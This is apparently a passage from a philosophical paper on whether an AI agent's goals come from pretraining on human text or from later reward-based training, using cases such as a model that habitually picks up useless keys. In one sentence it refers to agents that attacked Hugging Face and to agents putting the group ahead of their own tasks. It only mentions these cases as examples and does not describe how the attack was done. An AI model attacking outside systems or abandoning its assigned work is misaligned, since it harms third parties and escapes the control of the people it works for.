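Rewards for individual scores also wouldn't explain why some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks, though earlier training on human writing might. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text and is then trained further to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. Both stages shape the same weights. Nobody would say that the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to predict text, so a historical account has to count the later stage more than the earlier one in determining goals, and it would need to justify doing so, especially where the earlier stage explains the behavior better.

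The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the language model that kept picking up useless keys. In stories and games, people usually pick up keys because keys open doors. If the model's habit was reinforced because it got the model through doors, then taking a useless key is a mistake, like snapping at a pellet. If the habit was reinforced only because it matched what people had written, taking the key is not a mistake by that standard. To find out which, someone would have to trace the habit to particular training examples, but keys and doors might go together in nearly all of them. Engineers could train another copy on grids where keys are often useless, but that copy would have a different training history.
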